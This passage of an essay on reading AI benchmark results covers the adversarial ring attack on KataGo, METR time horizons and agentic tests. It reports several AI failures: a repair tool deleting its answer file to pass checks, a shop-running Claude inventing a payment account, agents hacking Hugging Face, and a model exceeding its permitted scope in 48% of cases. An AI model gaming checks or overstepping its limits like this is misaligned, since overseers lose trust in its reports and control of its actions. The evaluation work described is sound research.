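2. Only the attacker learned from these games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
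3. Whenever the attacker began winning often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search further.

Training the attacker took less than 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a strength well beyond any professional's. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

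The attacker lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. So although KataGo was far ahead of everyone else, it was not reliably better than people who knew the trick.

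### Why self-play leaves gaps

There was a good reason to expect self-play to prevent this. Each copy of the program tries to beat the other, so an obvious weakness should cost it games until training removes it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play even converge on a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But a real program learns only from the positions that its own games reach, and some positions hardly ever come up:

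share of games lost to a weakness = how often the position arises × chance of a fatal mistake there

A program can be extremely strong on average and still lose almost every game to one opponent. As an invented example, suppose a certain ring of stones arises in one self-play game in 100,000, and the program misplays it and loses 90% of the time. It therefore loses only about one self-play game in 111,000 to this weakness, so fixing it would barely improve its results in training. But an opponent who can bring about the same position in every game will win 90% of them.

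The copies of a Go program that play each other in training also share their mistakes. If one copy wrongly evaluates its ring of stones as safe, the other probably does too and doesn't try to capture it, so their games produce few examples of such rings being captured. The human team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row by split-pushing had likewise found a style of play that the program's training had not prepared it for.

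Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each worked well against existing attackers, but new attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practise from positions that arose in the attack | None for the original attacker | 91% with a different trick; 56% with a larger ring, against a later version that searched much further |
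| Alternate between training an attacker and training the defender, nine times | A few per cent | 81%; 42% for another attacker when the defender searched much further |
| Build a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the second defence won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as far. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. They suspect that self-play against an identical opponent causes the weakness, because the transformer version had it too, but they did not test this directly.

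Language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them, so this fault does recur in general models. Researchers had known since at least 2014, before the attacks on Go systems, that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Wang and colleagues then showed that neither superhuman average strength nor a great deal of search removes such weaknesses. More recent evidence from language models is somewhat encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training a model against an attacker that kept improving made it steadily more resistant to new attacks.

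### Are today's models unreliable in the same way?

General models also have surprising weak spots when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a benchmark they built from 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants.

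The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score by this stricter measure, 92.4%.

Occasional slips would account for much of the fall. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Someone who relies on a model for hundreds of simple steps will still meet many such slips. This fault is quite different from KataGo's, because the ring attack beat KataGo nearly every time, whereas the five best models succeeded at least once in every group of questions.

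The causes also seem to differ. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less with these than with text questions. This suggests a general difficulty in perceiving images accurately. KataGo, by contrast, received the exact position of every stone but evaluated the board incorrectly.

The exam is also a poor guide to how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if failing it would seem absurd for a leading model. These rules help find weak spots, but they fill the exam with questions that models are unusually likely to fail.

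Ordinary progress removes some weak spots. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and problems about everyday situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its website has now crossed out the claim that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

### Did anyone need games to predict this?

Krakovna's prediction about specification gaming has held up well, but games may have contributed little to it. Her list includes a non-game example, a tool for repairing computer programs. Its makers judged it by comparing a program's output with a file of correct answers, and the tool deleted the file and made the program output nothing. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark does something similar.

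Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes the fault without reference to games, as pursuing a stand-in for the true objective in a way that makes performance on that objective worse. Among people playing CoastRunners normally, those who hit more targets may well tend to race better, so the score looks like a sensible measure of racing. The agent went far outside the range of normal play, where a higher score no longer meant better racing. Laidlaw therefore proposes keeping a system's behaviour close to some reference behaviour while it pursues the reward.

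If optimising any imperfect measure can produce the fault, the boat race was weak evidence about language models. Researchers were training so many simple agents that someone was almost certain to find a case like it, whether or not later models would understand and follow their instructions. The race was useful mainly as a clear illustration of an argument that was already sound.

Collections of examples also cannot show how common a fault is, because people submit failures and not the agents that behaved as intended. A list of 60 cases could come from a fault that affects one agent in three or one in ten thousand. The newer experiments are better evidence because they count both the failed runs and the total, though someone still has to decide which runs count as failures. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block and AlphaGo's most surprising move against Lee Sedol on the same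 spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they knew of no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Epoch AI faced a similar difficulty when it banned a card that GPT-6 Astra had used within the rules.

Some of the faults that the nine small games from 2017 were designed to reveal did not recur in general models. All four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested scored close to the maximum on two of the games. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. In the other, it has to avoid whisky, which earns points but makes its later moves random. Two of the four models also did well at a game in which a friend or an enemy decides where the reward is. Broad training seems to have removed these faults, at least on small grids.

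Another game tests whether an agent avoids a forbidden shortcut only while a supervisor is watching. The models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so they failed, but without the change in behavior that the game was designed to detect. They also did badly when some lava was moved, so the ability to handle unfamiliar conditions remains a long-standing concern.

In the game about shutdown, an agent is supposed to let people interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect. It walked straight into the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked it up. Its score is therefore weak evidence against the worry that agents will resist shutdown.

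## How should a score on today's agentic benchmarks be read?

An agentic benchmark is a test in which a model takes many actions with tools to finish a task, such as repairing a program, filling in forms on a website or running a simulated shop. People now cite these tests in arguments about what AI will do next, as they once cited chess and Go. The tests share most of the features that made games convenient for AI.

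| Feature | A game such as Go | A benchmark of software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear score | One side wins | The repaired program passes its tests or fails them |
| Resettable setting | Every game starts from an empty board | Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files |
| Cheap practice | Millions of games of self-play | Many attempts at similar problems with automatic checks, each dearer than a game of Go |
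| Fixed rules | A list of legal moves | A fixed goal and budget, but the model can type any command |
| Lasting consequences | None | None, because the files are copies |

A developer who repairs a live payment system has few of these conveniences. A mistake can lose customers' money, the developer can't go back and try the day again, and poor design may not show until someone tries to change the code two years later.

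The biggest difference between benchmarks and games is that one general model takes many benchmarks, while Deep Blue could play only chess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. A narrow method could explain one of these scores but not all three, so together they are much better evidence of general capability than a win at Go.

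They are still weaker evidence than three unrelated achievements would be, because a company can train its model on each popular kind of test. A model trained heavily on ten kinds of task may look general on benchmarks for those tasks and then fail at an eleventh kind.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known agentic measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long those tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

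METR's method has five steps, and the programming blog emptysqua.re explains how it treats the human results:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that range from a few seconds to many hours.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock, with extra pay for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours.
3. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person took 1 hour and another took 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
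4. The model attempts the same tasks with no time limit.
5. METR fits a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

where h is the horizon, t is the length of the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

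Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. The values of h and b that best fit the results are 2 hours and 1.09.

| Time the task takes people | Successes out of ten | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The two hours in such a result are the time the task takes a person, and the model may need only ten minutes. The model also fails half of the tasks of that length, so the result doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. For anyone who needs it to succeed four times in five, the relevant task length on this curve is about 34 minutes of human time.

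The difference is just as large for real models. In 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Few employers would keep an assistant who failed one in five 25-minute jobs, so even the 80% horizon is a modest standard of reliability.

### The latest values and how far to trust them

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated earlier models' time horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

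| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

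METR warns that its numbers depend on which tasks it uses. When it changed the tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The latest models could do most of the tasks, so the tasks did little to distinguish between them.

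The horizon also depends on which people do the tasks in step 2. METR's 2025 paper reported that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A two-hour horizon may therefore equal much less than two hours of work by someone who knows the project. The paper also found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear goals or a setting that changes during the work.

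Two statistical checks this autumn suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but errors as large as the usual differences between people could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

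Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task that takes people ten times as long is not always harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' time horizons rose through most of that range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which made their progress in those years look larger than it was. Each doubling of the time horizon since then has probably required more improvement than the earlier ones did. Fithian proposes publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can judge their construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

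### Software that passes its tests

SWE-bench, the most popular test of software repair, gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs each project's own tests on their solutions. In a METR study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 model-written solutions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, for reasons that included poor quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

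Maintainers are also inconsistent. When METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them. After METR corrected for this, about half of the solutions that passed the tests still fell short of the maintainers' standard. But the models could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model dated from late 2025. The study shows that test scores overstate how much work was finished, but the models might have finished more with feedback.

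Controlled trials can measure how AI tools affect people's work. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The best models could already solve most SWE-bench problems then.

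METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least.

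The newest trial avoids this difficulty by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

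That is a large difference between two models released in the same year. The task also has a clear score, since anyone can time a program. The three trials tested different things, so their results do not form a trend from 19% slower to 1.8 times faster, but they show how quickly a finding about one year's tools can go out of date.

### Shops, freelance projects and office work

Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, has a model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and the one person who tried the task finished with $844. Claude's average includes some runs that failed completely after the model misread a delivery date.

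In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. Anthropic's staff enjoyed persuading it to make bad deals, which simulated customers don't do because they buy according to a formula. In a second phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though people could still persuade them to make bad deals.

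Different models ran the simulation and the shop, so the two results cannot show exactly how much the simulation overstated performance. They do show that the simulation left out customers who look for weaknesses. KataGo's developers had similarly missed the need for opponents who look for weaknesses in self-play.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

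These projects were long, and half of them had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours, so a low score is what anyone should expect of a model whose horizon was a few hours. The formula above shows how low. GPT-5's two horizons, 137 minutes and 25 minutes, imply a value of about 0.8 for b. For a task of 11.5 hours, that gives

odds of success = (137 ÷ 690)^0.8 ≈ 0.27

or a chance of about 21%. GPT-5 did about a twelfth as well as that. The calculation is rough, because many of the projects needed video or three-dimensional models and the time-horizon tasks did not. But it suggests that a horizon measured on software can greatly overstate what a model can do in other work. The index's 2025 scores are too old to describe the models of December 2026, whose horizons are more than ten times as long.

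More recently, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its daily work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, with roughly equal results, but neither reliably met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

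Epoch then repeated the exercise with six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI, Epoch's index of general ability. Eleven attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A model that met the standard on 6 of 11 tasks could have a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The pattern across kinds of task is more informative, and it matches the other studies.

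### The case for trusting the scores

A high score on one benchmark usually goes with high scores on others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in dozens of language models' results on standard tests. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks fairly accurately from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models. No comparable factor connected the game programs, because a chess program had no score at poker.

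The ECI relies on this pattern when it reduces many benchmarks to one number for each model, which loses some detail. Lee reports that at its release GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra was ahead overall, but Fable 5.1 would have been the better choice for programming. As with game scores, the common factor separates generations of models better than it separates competing models from the same generation.

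Extrapolating the scores has also worked better than most AI forecasting methods, and when it has been wrong, it has usually underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks. By November the longest horizon was around a working week, close to her 40-hour figure, though METR had changed its tasks again by then.

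A related forecast failed sooner. Researchers had measured the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning. They used data up to April 2026, and their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

Scores can rank models, but they are less useful for saying how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement or an enormous one, so scores cannot settle whether progress is speeding up.

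METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. The comparison uses points on the ECI, so "twice" is exact only if a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

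### The case for a growing gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote it up as papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

METR's November update supports this, although METR is better known for reporting the opposite trend. The update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

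There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning works best where developers can check results automatically. Benchmark developers also need automatic scoring, so they tend to test models on the kind of work that training improves most.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest published estimate of the gap. OpenAI and Google have released their models' success rates on tasks that their own employees give them. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and got 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes).

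Much of that ratio may come from the conversion. METR had measured the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 in February at about an hour. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about four hours by September, which is 20 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133. Employees also sometimes ask for things nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. Even a factor of 20 would be a serious warning against treating a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office.

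The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. In a 2025 paper, METR found that models were improving at messy tasks about as fast as at tidy ones, though from a lower level. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. But people give better models harder work, so success rates can stay level while ability rises. Showing that the gap is growing would require giving successive models the same open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

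Even reliable success at tasks may matter less than it seems to. Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from automating a whole process, and further still from speeding up progress. He cites software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release products somewhat faster, but they still need their engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

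### One result from 2026, read four ways

In October 2026, for example, Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the easiest setting and 17% at the hardest. It won 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel.

The specialised program Amber Eye scores highly, so a high score does not require general ability. As far as anyone knows, Astra had no specialised training for the game, but it could have relied on old advice about it, so Epoch also tested it on the sequel. Suppose a model that relied on old advice had a 20% chance of matching Astra's result on the sequel, and a model that could work out unfamiliar cards had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 3, which would raise even odds to a 75% probability that Astra can work out unfamiliar cards. These figures are invented, and the real ratio might be lower because the two games have a lot in common. A stricter test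 would change what familiar cards do, so that the old advice became misleading. Astra's results in mathematics and computer use are better evidence of its breadth than another score at the same game would be.

Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that does well at the game may be better suited to computer-based work, because the game requires it to click on the right things over a long period. Computer use did improve at the same time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. But Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for open-ended office work in the same month that Epoch published the game results. The claim holds up for computer tasks with a clear result, but nothing in the game supports extending it to tasks that need judgement.

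Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game at all. A win rate exaggerates some improvements and hides others, because one death ends a run. If a run had 20 dangerous fights, a player with a 97% chance of surviving each one would win 54% of runs, and a player with a 99.5% chance would win 90%. So the jump in the score is a poor measure of how much better the models became. The claim that models are improving quickly is still well supported, because in the same six months they also made large, unrelated gains in mathematics, in breaking into computer networks and at an obscure board game.

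The models' excessive caution at the hardest setting could matter in other work where avoiding every early risk leads to a worse result later. To find out, researchers would have to look for the same habit in, for example, a simulated business. Researchers should also expect particular faults to disappear quickly. After an incident in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI already knew about this fault when it designed the test, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about faults nobody has noticed yet.

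### How long a negative result lasts

The 17% at the hardest setting is a negative result of sorts. Models mastered the easiest setting quickly, so anyone who cites the 17% should give the date and the model.

For tasks with a measured trend, a rough calculation is possible:

months until a task is within the 50% horizon = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ present horizon)

A task that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours, is four times as long as a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in about seven months, in the middle of 2027. METR's original trend gave a range of 2027 to 2031 for tasks of that length. The calculation applies only to tasks like METR's and a 50% success rate.

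Much public expectation has lagged behind such trends. Mollick (2026) recalls in *The Organizational AI Gap* that even after this autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics, betting markets expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 and one leading mathematician expected none before 2050, but the proof arrived within weeks.

No one has measured a comparable doubling time for work that depends on judgement. Epoch's July finding that models do not learn a board game from practice held for about four months. Its finding that models do not meet its standard for employees has so far held through one new generation of models. The only way to learn when that finding stops being true is to keep repeating the test.
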